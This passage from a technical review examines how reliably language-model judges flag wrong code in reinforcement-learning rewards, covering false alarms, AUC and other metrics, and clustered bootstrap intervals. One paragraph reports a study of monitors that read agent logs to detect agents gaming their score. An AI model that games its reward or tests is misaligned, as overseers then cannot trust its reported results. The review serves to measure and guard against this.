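To find out why judges go wrong, Crupi and colleagues read 15 misses and 15 false alarms from each of their eight judges. In 37% of the misses, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a check for null values that the description explicitly required. In another 32%, it lacked the context to recognise that a correct solution needed a particular object from the surrounding codebase. A further 27% came from ambiguous requirements, which are hard to blame on the judge.

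Each judge contributed equally to this sample, so the percentages describe weak models at least as much as GPT-4-turbo. Missing context can't fully explain the judges' unreliability, because they were about equally unreliable when Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only self-contained functions.

In 33% of the false alarms, the judge hallucinated, either criticising statements that weren't in the function or complaining that the code missed a requirement it met. In 19%, it misunderstood what a statement does. In a few cases, the judge had correctly rejected faulty code that the tests wrongly passed.

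False alarms outnumber missed bugs in more recent work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a version containing a known bug. They showed five models one program at a time and asked whether it met the requirement. They tried three prompts. One asked only for yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The table gives the results on MBPP, the task collection Zhang also used. Each cell shows the share of buggy programs accepted, then the share of correct programs rejected.

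| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% / 35.9% | 0.0% / 74.1% | near 0% / 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% / 58.5% | 6.9% / 55.7% | 5.4% / 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% / 34.7% | 11.1% / 35.1% | 7.7% / 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% / 74.7% | 0.4% / 91.9% | 1.9% / 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5.3% / 60.9% | 7.1% / 47.8% | 4.3% / 74.3% |

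Asking for an explanation roughly doubled GPT-4o's false alarms and eliminated its few misses. But the same prompt reduced Mistral's false alarms and barely changed Claude's. When the prompt also asked for a fix, all five models had more false alarms and at least slightly fewer misses than with the verdict-only prompt.

This result probably differs from the finding that reasoning makes judges better because the explanation came after the verdict. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, and a language model writes its output in order, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. The reasoning models in CodeJudgeBench and *Aletheia* reasoned before giving theirs. Jin and Chen's experiment mostly changed what the judge was asked to do. Two of the prompt's three steps cover what to do if the code is wrong, which may well suggest to the judge that it is wrong.

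These results also don't show whether the longer prompts made GPT-4o worse at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones or only made it stricter. A stricter judge could rank the programs exactly as before but apply a higher threshold for accepting them. Asking the judge to state the probability that each program is correct would help separate the two effects.

Either way, false alarms on this scale matter for rewards. Suppose 15 of 100 accepted programs are false passes, roughly the rate Zhang found on MBPP for one small model before training. At GPT-4o's verdict-only rates, the judge would catch about 14 of them but flag about 31 of the 85 genuine passes. With the explanation prompt, it would catch all 15 but flag 63 genuine passes. The real figures could easily be worse, because these rates were measured on known bugs that didn't have to get past any tests.

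Some of the apparent false alarms may be justified rejections. Jin and Chen treat the benchmark's own solutions as correct, but Zhang's audit found that some of MBPP's solutions are wrong or follow unstated conventions. These flaws seem very unlikely to explain rejection rates of 60% or 90%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the judge claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. The judge invented a requirement in another 14.1%, claimed a boundary error (such as `<` where the code should have `<=`) in 13.2%, and misread the task in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Presentation also affects judges. Removing the comments from programs slightly lowered judges' average accuracy on CodeJudgeBench, and in *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) shifted verdicts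 by changing cues in the judge's prompt while leaving the code alone.

Jin and Chen removed many of the false alarms by running code. When a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, a script ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests generated by GPT-4o. The script reversed the rejection if both versions passed and behaved identically, or if only the original passed. GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its misses rose from 0% to 0.4%.

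This is no longer execution-free judging, and it would be riskier with false passes because the reward tests can't expose them. Only the newly generated tests could then keep the script from overruling a correct rejection.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge gets full credit for rejecting a wrong program even if the line it objects to is correct. A judge that rejects programs for bad reasons may be responding to something that accompanies bugs in one set of programs but not in another. This matters less if the only goal is to flag suspicious code for a human.

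Crupi and colleagues found signs that GPT-4-turbo tends to reject altered code even when the change is harmless. They took 332 correct functions that both it and GPT-3.5 had accepted and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained a small, automatically generated bug. The other behaved identically to the original but had a superficial change, such as a renamed variable or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. On the Python functions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy copies but also 36% of the harmless ones, so some of its success at finding bugs may have come from this tendency.

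Jin and Chen took buggy programs that a judge had correctly rejected and had GPT-4o check whether the judge's explanation matched the recorded type of bug. The explanation matched in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The explanations almost always got the symptom right, but the symptom was often just "incorrect output", which is easy to guess once the judge has decided that the program is wrong.

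The match rates may understate how often the judge finds the actual bug. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops when `n` reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge's explanation identified that condition, so a developer reading it would have found the bug. It still counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic, while the label was a wrong value.

Other explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the program while arguing in its explanation that the code was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did the reverse, accepting programs while describing faults in them.

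*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) scored judges separately on their verdict and on the defect they named. It used 32 Python programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves, and an invalid copy of each that still ran but had a flipped sign, a spurious term or a disabled step. Variants that changed only comments or variable names brought the total to 256 programs. Two Gemini models first judged each program by reading alone, giving a yes-or-no verdict and a score from 0 to 10. They could then run or modify the simulation up to six times and revise their answers.

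The newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 93% of the time from reading alone at its higher reasoning setting, and running the code raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. Running the code raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning by 9.3 points.

Another language model then graded the judges' explanations for the programs they had correctly identified as invalid. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, 21% of the explanations made a false claim about the code and 31% identified none of the lines that caused the problem. The model often identified the effects of a flipped sign, such as values growing without limit, but attributed them to another part of the program.

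The models wrote these explanations after they had been able to run the code, so the percentages may not apply to judges that only read it. Those judges can't watch values grow without limit and have to find a fault in the text. The grader could also have made mistakes. But under the same conditions, the newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did far better. It identified at least one of the altered lines in every case, and only 3% to 5% of its explanations contained a false claim. Wrong reasons may therefore become less of a problem as models improve, at least for planted errors in short, textbook-style programs.

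## What the area under the curve measures and what it leaves out

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows a judge's results at every level of strictness, so we can use it to check whether a judge has become worse at telling right code from wrong or only stricter. The yes-or-no verdicts that Jin and Chen collected couldn't show which of these effects longer prompts had on GPT-4o.

### From scores to a curve

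Suppose a judge reads seven programs that passed their reward tests. Three are false passes, with suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The other four are genuine passes, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To act on these scores, someone has to choose a cut-off and flag every program that scores at or above it. The *detection rate* is the share of false passes flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine passes flagged. Each cut-off gives a pair of rates, called an *operating point*.

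| Flag scores of at least | False passes flagged | Genuine passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The ROC curve plots each row as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, and joins the points with straight lines. Lowering the cut-off moves the judge up and to the right along its curve. A judge that only becomes stricter stays on the same curve, so a higher curve means the judge has become better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

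The AUC is the area under this curve. Each genuine pass takes up a quarter of the width, and the height over that quarter is the share of false passes that score higher. The height is 1/3 over the genuine pass at 0.7, because only the false pass at 0.9 scores higher. The curve slopes from 2/3 up to 1 over the genuine pass at 0.3, because two false passes score higher and the third ties with it, so the average height there is 5/6. The height is 1 over the last two. The AUC is the average of 1/3, 5/6, 1 and 1, which is 0.79.

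Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 12 ways to pair a false pass with a genuine pass. The false pass at 0.9 scores higher than all four genuine passes, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two and ties with one, which counts as half. The total is 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79. The 9.5 is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that it is equivalent to the AUC.

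Software usually calculates this count from ranks instead of comparing every pair, since a set of 217 false passes and 1,225 genuine ones has 265,825 pairs. It ranks all the programs from least to most suspicious and gives tied programs their average rank. In the example, the false passes have ranks 7, 5 and 3.5, which add up to 15.5. Subtracting the lowest possible total for three programs, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, gives 9.5, the number of pairs in which the false pass is rated more suspicious, with each tie counted as half.

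A judge that gives every program the same score gets an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. A judge with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score incorrect programs higher than correct ones. Reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, and *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* suggests taking the larger of the two as a measure's performance. That would overstate a code judge's performance, because nobody could tell that its scores needed reversing without already knowing which programs were correct.

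### Ties and coarse scores

A tie counts as half because a coin toss would order the two programs correctly half the time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *ACES* for programs ranked by the votes of automatically generated tests, where ties are common.

Coarse scores usually lower the AUC. If the judge in the example reported only whether its suspicion was at least 0.5, it would flag two of the three false passes and one of the four genuine ones. Six of the 12 pairs would be in the right order and five would be tied, for an AUC of 8.5/12, or 0.71. The judge would assess the code in the same way but report less of its assessment. Rounding can also raise the AUC if it turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

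The larger problem with a coarse scale is that no cut-off can separate programs with the same score. If a third of the programs tie for the top score, even the strictest cut-off flags either all of them or none.

### Why researchers use AUC here

The right cut-off depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss, which differs between training runs. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, so researchers can compare two judges before deciding how to use them.

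AUC also doesn't depend on how common wrong programs are. If the example had ten copies of each genuine pass, 95 of the 120 pairs would be in the right order (counting ties as half), and the AUC would still be 0.79. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) makes the general point that the probability AUC describes means the same thing whatever the balance of the classes. This is useful for false passes because their share varies widely between tasks and models, and because researchers often add wrong programs to a test to have enough of them.

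But this only holds if the extra programs are of the same kind. AUCs measured on different *item pools* (the fixed sets of programs judges are tested on) are hard to compare. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), twelve models judged their own solutions to very hard contest problems, so each was tested on a different pool. ChatGPT-4o had the highest AUC, 0.84, and o4-mini had one of the lowest, 0.63. But o4-mini solved about 16% of the problems per attempt, and ChatGPT-4o about 1%. ChatGPT-4o's few correct solutions probably came from the easiest problems, which could have made them easy to recognise. With so few correct solutions, its AUC is also very imprecise. These figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT-4o was the better judge.

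### Two judges with similar AUCs

Zhang had two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each write four programs for each of the 378 MBPP tasks. Each model then judged its own programs that had passed the reward tests, and the extra tests determined which of those programs were labeled correct. DeepSeek's AUC was 0.617 and MiMo's was 0.639. Both are better than guessing, and the difference between them is small compared with their uncertainty.

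At a cut-off of 0.5, a judge flags any program it rates as more likely wrong than right. DeepSeek did this much more often than MiMo. It flagged 64 of its 217 false passes and 175 of its 1,225 genuine passes, while MiMo flagged 17 of its 175 false passes and 37 of its 1,110 genuine passes. The table shows measures calculated from these counts. *Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are wrong.

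| At a cut-off of 0.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiMo-v2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Precision | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Precision if 1% of programs were wrong | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.15 | 0.11 |
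| Youden's J | 0.15 | 0.06 |

DeepSeek caught three times as large a share of its false passes as MiMo did, but it also wrongly flagged more than four times as large a share of its genuine passes. Withholding the reward from every program flagged at this cut-off would only slightly reduce the share of false passes among rewarded programs, from 15.0% to 12.7% for DeepSeek and from 13.6% to 12.8% for MiMo.

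Zhang did not preregister these counts and treats them as diagnostic only, attributing MiMo's low flag rate to its general style of judging rather than leniency towards its own work. MiMo also rarely flagged genuine passes. Its output was inconsistent about the cut-off. Going by its stated probabilities, it rejected 17 of the false passes and 37 of the genuine passes, but going by its written verdicts, it rejected 26 and 56. The counts give only one point on each judge's curve, so they don't show whether a different cut-off would make MiMo behave like DeepSeek.

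Precision depends heavily on how common wrong programs are. If 100 of 10,000 accepted programs (1%) were wrong, a judge with DeepSeek's rates would flag about 29 of the wrong programs and 1,414 of the 9,900 right ones. Only about 2% of the flagged programs would be wrong, so a human reviewer would read 49 of them for every bug. At MiMo's rates, the judge would flag about 10 wrong programs and 330 right ones, or 35 flagged programs per bug. Both judges' AUCs would be the same as before.

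The odds make the calculation easier to generalise:

**odds that a flagged program is wrong = odds before judging × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate**

DeepSeek's detection rate is about 2.1 times its false-alarm rate, and MiMo's is about 2.9 times. When one program in 100 is wrong, correct programs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so a flagged program is as likely wrong as right only if the detection rate is 99 times the false-alarm rate. To reach that ratio, a judge that caught half the false passes would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

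Two judges can have the same AUC but suit different uses. Suppose one judge gives 30% of the false passes higher scores than any genuine pass, and scores everything else at random. Its AUC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A second judge gives 30% of the genuine passes lower scores than any false pass, and scores the rest at random. Its AUC is also 0.65. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first judge catches about 31% of the false passes and the second only 1.4%, but the second would be more useful for deciding which programs need no further checking.

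### What other measures answer

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It is a poor guide when most programs are correct. In the table, both of Zhang's judges were less accurate than a rule that accepts every program. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and it gives no credit for accepting correct programs. It is useful if the main aim is to find wrong programs without too many false alarms. But MiMo's verdicts had a lower F1 than flagging every program would have had.

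The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one showing whether the judge flagged each program and the other whether the program is wrong. It is zero for random flagging and uses all four kinds of outcome, so neither of the trivial rules above can do well on it. It still changes with the share of wrong programs. If 1% of programs were wrong and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, DeepSeek's coefficient would fall from 0.15 to 0.04.

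*Youden's J* is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the ROC plot, it is the height of the judge's operating point above the diagonal for random guessing. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for evaluating language-model judges by J because it doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs and treats correct and wrong programs alike. J also determines how well a judge can compare two models' error rates. Suppose 10% of one model's accepted programs and 20% of another's are wrong. A judge with a J of 0.15 would flag only 1.5 percentage points more of the second model's programs, assuming its detection and false-alarm rates are the same for both models. That assumption is doubtful because judges find some models' mistakes much harder to spot than others'.

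For rewards, J has the drawback that it weights a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of misses equally. When 1% of programs are wrong, a point of false alarms affects 99 times as many programs as a point of misses.

If false alarms are the main constraint, *detection at a fixed false-alarm rate* is more informative, such as the share of false passes caught when the judge flags no more than 1% of genuine passes. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes that a false-alarm rate of 10% may already be too high when the class of interest is rare, which makes much of the area under an ordinary ROC curve irrelevant. It therefore also measures the area over only the usable false-alarm rates. Both measures need many genuine passes. With only 100, a 1% limit allows a single false alarm, so one oddly written program could change the result.

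The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall. *Average precision*, a common way to calculate the area under it, is the mean of the precisions at the cut-offs that just flag each false pass. In the seven-program example, those precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so average precision is 0.76. With ten copies of each genuine pass, average precision falls to 0.43, although the AUC is unchanged.

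AUC and average precision can differ widely. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulation with a rare positive class in which the AUC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32. Random scores would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of wrong programs, so 0.32 is excellent if 1% of programs are wrong and almost worthless if 30% are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* disputes the common advice that the precision-recall area is always better for rare classes, and says that a measure's purpose determines whether it should depend on class frequency. For a judge of rewards, the precision-recall area seems most useful when the test pool has a realistic share of false passes. It would be too optimistic on a pool with extra wrong programs.

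Some tests use pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. Erfanian and colleagues planted invented methods and similar errors in real code, and gave a judge credit for a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. Eight judges scored between 52.3% and 92.1% on this measure, called *both-correct pair accuracy*. A judge that accepted everything or rejected everything would score 0%, and one that tossed a coin for each program would score 25% on average. The measure is more demanding than AUC in one respect. A judge that gave the incorrect program a 60% chance of being correct and the correct program 90% would rank them correctly, but would get no credit for the pair if it accepted both.

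None of these measures shows whether a judge's stated probabilities match how often programs are correct. A judge is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the programs it calls 80% likely to be correct are correct. To measure *expected calibration error*, researchers sort programs into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of programs that are correct, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of programs in each bin.

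Calibration and ranking are separate abilities. If 15% of programs are wrong, a judge that gives every program an 85% chance of being correct has no calibration error, but its AUC is 0.5. The AUC would be 1 if the judge gave every right program a 2% chance and every wrong one 1%, though it would be very poorly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a pool where 15% of programs are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, and its scores for right programs and for wrong programs were distributed as before, a program it rated 50% likely to be wrong would have only about a 5% chance of being wrong. This matters if a training system uses the judge's probability as a reward or applies a fixed cut-off to it.

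### Four judges on one programming contest

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) scored four judges by many of these measures on the same 517 programs. Fifteen participants had submitted the programs as solutions to 13 new contest problems, using any AI tools they liked. The contest's system accepted 158 of them. Of the rest, 192 gave wrong answers, 147 were too slow and 20 didn't compile.

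Each judge received the full problem statement and the submitted code, but not the verdict, and stated the probability that the contest would accept the program. In the main condition, it also received up to 12,000 characters of the participant's earlier conversations with AI tools about the problem, where available. In another condition, it received only the problem and the code, which is closer to the setup of the execution-free judges discussed so far.

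This is not a test of spotting false passes, because no reward tests had filtered the programs first.

| Judge | AUC, problem and code only | AUC, with conversations | Precision-recall area | Matthews correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
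| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The last three columns also come from the condition with conversations. Amin and colleagues treated accepted programs as the positive class. This doesn't change the AUC, because ranking correct programs higher is the same as ranking incorrect ones lower. It does change the precision-recall area, which here measures how well a judge picks out correct programs. Random scores would give an area of about 0.31.

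DeepSeek was best on every measure in the table, so the choice of measure doesn't change which model comes first. GPT-5.2 ranked programs somewhat better than Gemini but had a lower Matthews correlation, though either difference could be due to chance. The clearest disagreement is between ranking and calibration, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini had fairly similar AUCs but Gemini's calibration error was more than twice as large. When Gemini or Claude gave a program a probability of being correct above 0.85, the contest accepted it only 40% to 50% of the time. Using those probabilities directly as rewards would give many wrong programs too much reward.

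The judges' scales were also coarse. Each judge used between 10 and 31 distinct probabilities in the main condition, and Gemini gave exactly 1.00 to 181 of the 517 submissions. Accepting only the submissions that Gemini scored 1.00, the strictest cut-off available, would still let through about one in five of the incorrect programs.

A cut-off that looks good on one small pool of programs may not work on another, so choosing it on the same programs used to report the result can make a judge look better than it is. To avoid this, Amin and colleagues divided the submissions into ten groups and chose the cut-off for each group using only the other nine. When judges saw only the problem and the code, this lowered GPT-5.2's Matthews correlation by 62.5% and DeepSeek's by about 1%.

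AUC also depends heavily on what information the judges receive. In an earlier run, they received only a problem's identifier, not its statement. Supplying the statement and the relevant conversations raised every judge's AUC by 0.13 to 0.30, though some of DeepSeek's increase may come from a change of model between the runs.

Amin and colleagues then tested whether a judge can detect a defect added to a good program. They took 134 accepted programs and made copies with one deliberate defect, such as a loop that stops one step early or a plus sign changed to a minus. Other copies had a harmless edit, such as an added comment. For programs whose originals the judge had rated at 0.5 or higher, they measured how often a defect lowered the judge's probability more than a harmless edit did. This is also an AUC, computed from changes in score.

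Claude scored about as well on this test (0.84) as DeepSeek (0.85) and GPT-5.2 (0.87), although it had been the worst at ranking real submissions. Gemini scored lowest, at 0.75. Claude reacted to only 1 of 129 harmless edits, while DeepSeek reacted to 27 of 180. One possible explanation for Claude's stronger showing is that it handles differences between problems and coding styles poorly, and comparing a program with its own edited copy removes them. Ranking real submissions is closer to what a judge would do when giving real rewards, because it would have no unbroken original to compare against.

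### Comparing a judge with cheap cues

An AUC of 0.64 is better than guessing, which scores 0.5, but program length alone can also beat guessing. Harder tasks tend to need longer programs and also produce more mistakes, so longer programs tend to be wrong more often. The AUC of a simple cue like length, measured on the same programs, is called a *baseline*. A judge that doesn't exceed this baseline ranks the programs no better than a line count would.

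*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) measured several baselines while testing a way to detect wrong code from a model's internal attention patterns. For programs that a DeepSeek-Coder model wrote for MBPP, a classifier based only on program length had an AUC of 0.554, while Self-Eval, which asks a language model to assess the code, got 0.510. On the harder BigCodeBench tasks, Self-Eval got 0.529 and Pylint, a tool that scans Python code for errors and poor style, got 0.612. The length classifier was trained on labelled programs from other tasks, an advantage Self-Eval lacked. These models are also much weaker than current judges. Even so, reporting Self-Eval's AUC without the baselines would have hidden that methods that need less computation did better.

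The baseline has to come from the same programs the judge scored, because cues vary between pools of programs. On MBPP, the length classifier's AUC was 0.595 for StarCoder2's programs and 0.554 for the other model's. Comparing a judge's score on one model's programs with a baseline from the other's could easily make a difference between the pools look like skill.

Code length alone had a slightly higher AUC than the scores of either of Zhang's two judges, measured on nearly the same programs. This doesn't prove that the judges relied on length, because two measures can have similar AUCs while ranking different programs correctly. A more direct check is to compare programs of similar length, or to see whether adding the judge's score to length improves the ranking. Judges could also use a different shortcut, such as recognising which tasks tend to have bad solutions, and ruling that out requires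 comparing programs written for the same task.

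## How uncertainty is estimated when programs share tasks

If Zhang had tested the same judges on a different few hundred tasks, their AUCs would have been somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that difference could plausibly be. The simplest formulas treat every program as independent evidence, but programs written for the same task tend to be right or wrong together, and a judge tends to misread them together. These formulas therefore give intervals that are too narrow, by a factor of more than six in one of Zhang's results.

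### How 2,821 records can be worth 66

The audit of false passes traced all 97 records on Mbpp/267 to faulty extra tests. Because these records share a task, those after the first few add almost nothing to an estimate of how often false passes are real bugs. If the task's tests had been sound, all 97 could have been classified as real bugs.

Overall, the audit confirmed 1,342 of 2,821 records as wrong code, or 47.57%. If the records were independent, the standard error of that share would be

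**√(0.4757 × 0.5243 ÷ 2,821) = 0.0094**

The 95% binomial interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 45.7% to 49.4%. Zhang calls this interval "tighter (and wrong)" and reports one based on resampling whole tasks, which runs from 36.4% to 60.5%.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent records that would give an interval as wide as the honest one. Zhang's interval spans 24.1 points, so its standard error is about 24.1 ÷ 3.92 = 6.15 points. Solving the formula above for the number of records gives

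**0.4757 × 0.5243 ÷ 0.0615² ≈ 66**

The 2,821 records therefore give about as precise an estimate of the share as 66 independent records would. The figure of 66 is approximate because the interval isn't quite symmetric around 47.57%.

Auditing more records from the same tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty in the share. If every task has *m* records whose verdicts correlate at *ρ*, the variance of the share is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for the same number of independent records. At a correlation of 0.5, ten records from one task give as much information as about 1.8 independent records, and a thousand give as much as just under 2.

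Zhang's records are also spread very unevenly across tasks. The 18 tasks with the most false passes account for about half of the total, so the share depends heavily on the audit's decisions about a few tasks. The average that counts each task equally has a narrower interval, from 74.9% to 86.2%, but it can't replace the share because it describes a typical task rather than a typical rewarded false pass.

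Repeating the training doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang trained the Qwen model five times with different random seeds, and the audited shares were 47.2%, 45.7%, 47.5%, 47.8% and 49.7%. The interval calculated from their spread is about 45.8% to 49.3%, almost the same as the binomial one. The runs agree so closely because they used the same 250 training tasks, and 13 tasks were among the twenty with the most false passes in every run. The interval therefore indicates what another run on the same tasks would probably give, but not what a run on other tasks would give.

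For the other two model families, Zhang published seed-based 90% intervals of 43.2% to 47.5% for the deepseek-coder model and 61.8% to 63.8% for Llama. These look far more precise than the Qwen interval mainly because they leave out the variation between tasks.

Understated standard errors seem to be common in tests of language models generally. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites standard errors that more than tripled once the calculation accounted for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

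### Resampling whole tasks

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing many new data sets from the existing one and measuring how much the result varies. The *task-cluster bootstrap* draws whole tasks instead of single programs. For a judge's AUC on a pool of 378 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 378 tasks at random with replacement. Some tasks come up more than once, and about 37% don't come up at all.
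2. Keep every program from each drawn task, with its label and suspicion score. A task that came up twice contributes all its programs twice.
3. Recompute the AUC over all pairs of a false pass and a genuine pass in the new pool.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 AUCs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The procedure reuses the judge's original scores, so it doesn't rerun the judge. Zhang used this method for the judge experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC on its own programs was 0.617, and the table shows how the interval around it depends on what counts as an independent observation.

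| Treated as independent | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of programs | 265,825 | 0.615 to 0.619 |
| Programs | 1,442 | about 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Tasks | up to 378 | 0.555 to 0.679 |

The interval based on pairs is far too narrow because each false pass appears in 1,225 pairs, so a judge that badly misreads one program gets hundreds of pairs wrong. The middle row uses a standard approximation to the variance formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, which accounts for programs appearing in many pairs but not for programs sharing tasks. Only the interval in the last row is Zhang's.

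Resampling tasks makes this interval about 1.5 times as wide as treating programs as independent does. DeepSeek wrote only four programs per task, so the interval could at most roughly double in width, even if a judge's errors on all four were always identical. The correction for the audited share is much larger because the audit had far more repetition, with tasks that had 81 and 97 records.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they take several measurements from one patient or animal. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* compared bootstraps on simulated data of this kind. An ordinary bootstrap over single measurements gave reliable intervals only when differences between subjects were negligible. The cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws subjects and then measurements within each subject, both gave intervals that contained the true AUC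 in close to 95% of simulations or more. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals contained it most often, but they were wider.

The experimenter has to re-estimate, in every resample, anything estimated from the same data. For example, *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* resampled patients who each had several lesions, and refitted its statistical model 1,000 times. With a code judge, this applies to a cut-off chosen to maximise some measure on the test programs. Keeping the original cut-off in every resample would leave out the uncertainty about where to put it.

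It isn't always obvious what to resample. In the programming contest where four judges scored 517 submissions, Amin and colleagues resampled the 184 *trajectories*, each consisting of one participant's attempts at one problem. When they resampled the 13 problems instead, the intervals became 1.76 times as wide on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval widened from 0.633–0.763 to 0.589–0.813, and DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2's lead over Claude, which had seemed clear, were no longer clear.

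Amin and colleagues treat the wider intervals as a robustness check. These intervals seem more relevant than the main ones for a judge that will score programs during training, because most of those programs will be for problems that weren't in the test.

### Few tasks and lopsided results

A resample may contain no false passes, and then its AUC is undefined. If all the false passes came from 2 of 20 tasks, about 12% of resamples would contain none. One could discard those resamples and report how many there were, or draw the tasks with false passes separately from the rest so that every resample has some. With either option, the result still depends on two tasks. The 217 false passes in Zhang's DeepSeek pool came from 65 tasks, so a resample without any is practically impossible.

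An AUC is imprecise when there are few false passes, even without clustering. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether language models could tell from an agent's logs whether it was gaming its score. One monitor had an AUC of 0.80, but only 14 of the episodes contained an attempt to game the score, and the interval ran from 0.66 to 0.93. The monitor met the preregistered target of 0.70 because the rule applied to the point estimate, although the interval includes values below the target.

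The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. For a simple average over equal-sized clusters, the percentile interval is about 3% too narrow with 65 clusters, 14% with 13 and 37% with five. The AUC is more complicated than an average, but the pattern should be similar, so even the wider intervals from Amin and colleagues' 13 problems are probably somewhat too narrow.

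Percentile intervals have another weakness when the resampled values are skewed. An AUC near 1 has little room to rise but plenty to fall, so its resampled values have a long lower tail. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval adjusts for this by using different percentiles, perhaps the 1st and the 96th instead of the 2.5th and the 97.5th. One correction depends on how many resampled AUCs fall below the original estimate, which should be about half. The other depends on skewness, which the method estimates by leaving out one task at a time.

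The choice of interval method usually matters little when there are plenty of tasks and the AUC is far from 1. Zhang reports percentile intervals for the judges and found that the BCa intervals broadly agreed. The choice matters more when there are few units. Zhang compared training on the weak tests with training on the extra tests, using five seeds for each, and the difference on unseen tasks was 0.20 percentage points. Across six interval methods, the upper end of the 90% interval ranged from 0.70 points (BCa) to 1.07 points (a method that flips the signs of the seeds' differences). All six were below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points, so the conclusion didn't depend on the interval method.

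### Formulas instead of resampling

Formulas can also give an interval for an AUC without random draws. The best known is by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* warns that this formula is appropriate only for independent observations and credits Obuchowski with extending it to clustered data.

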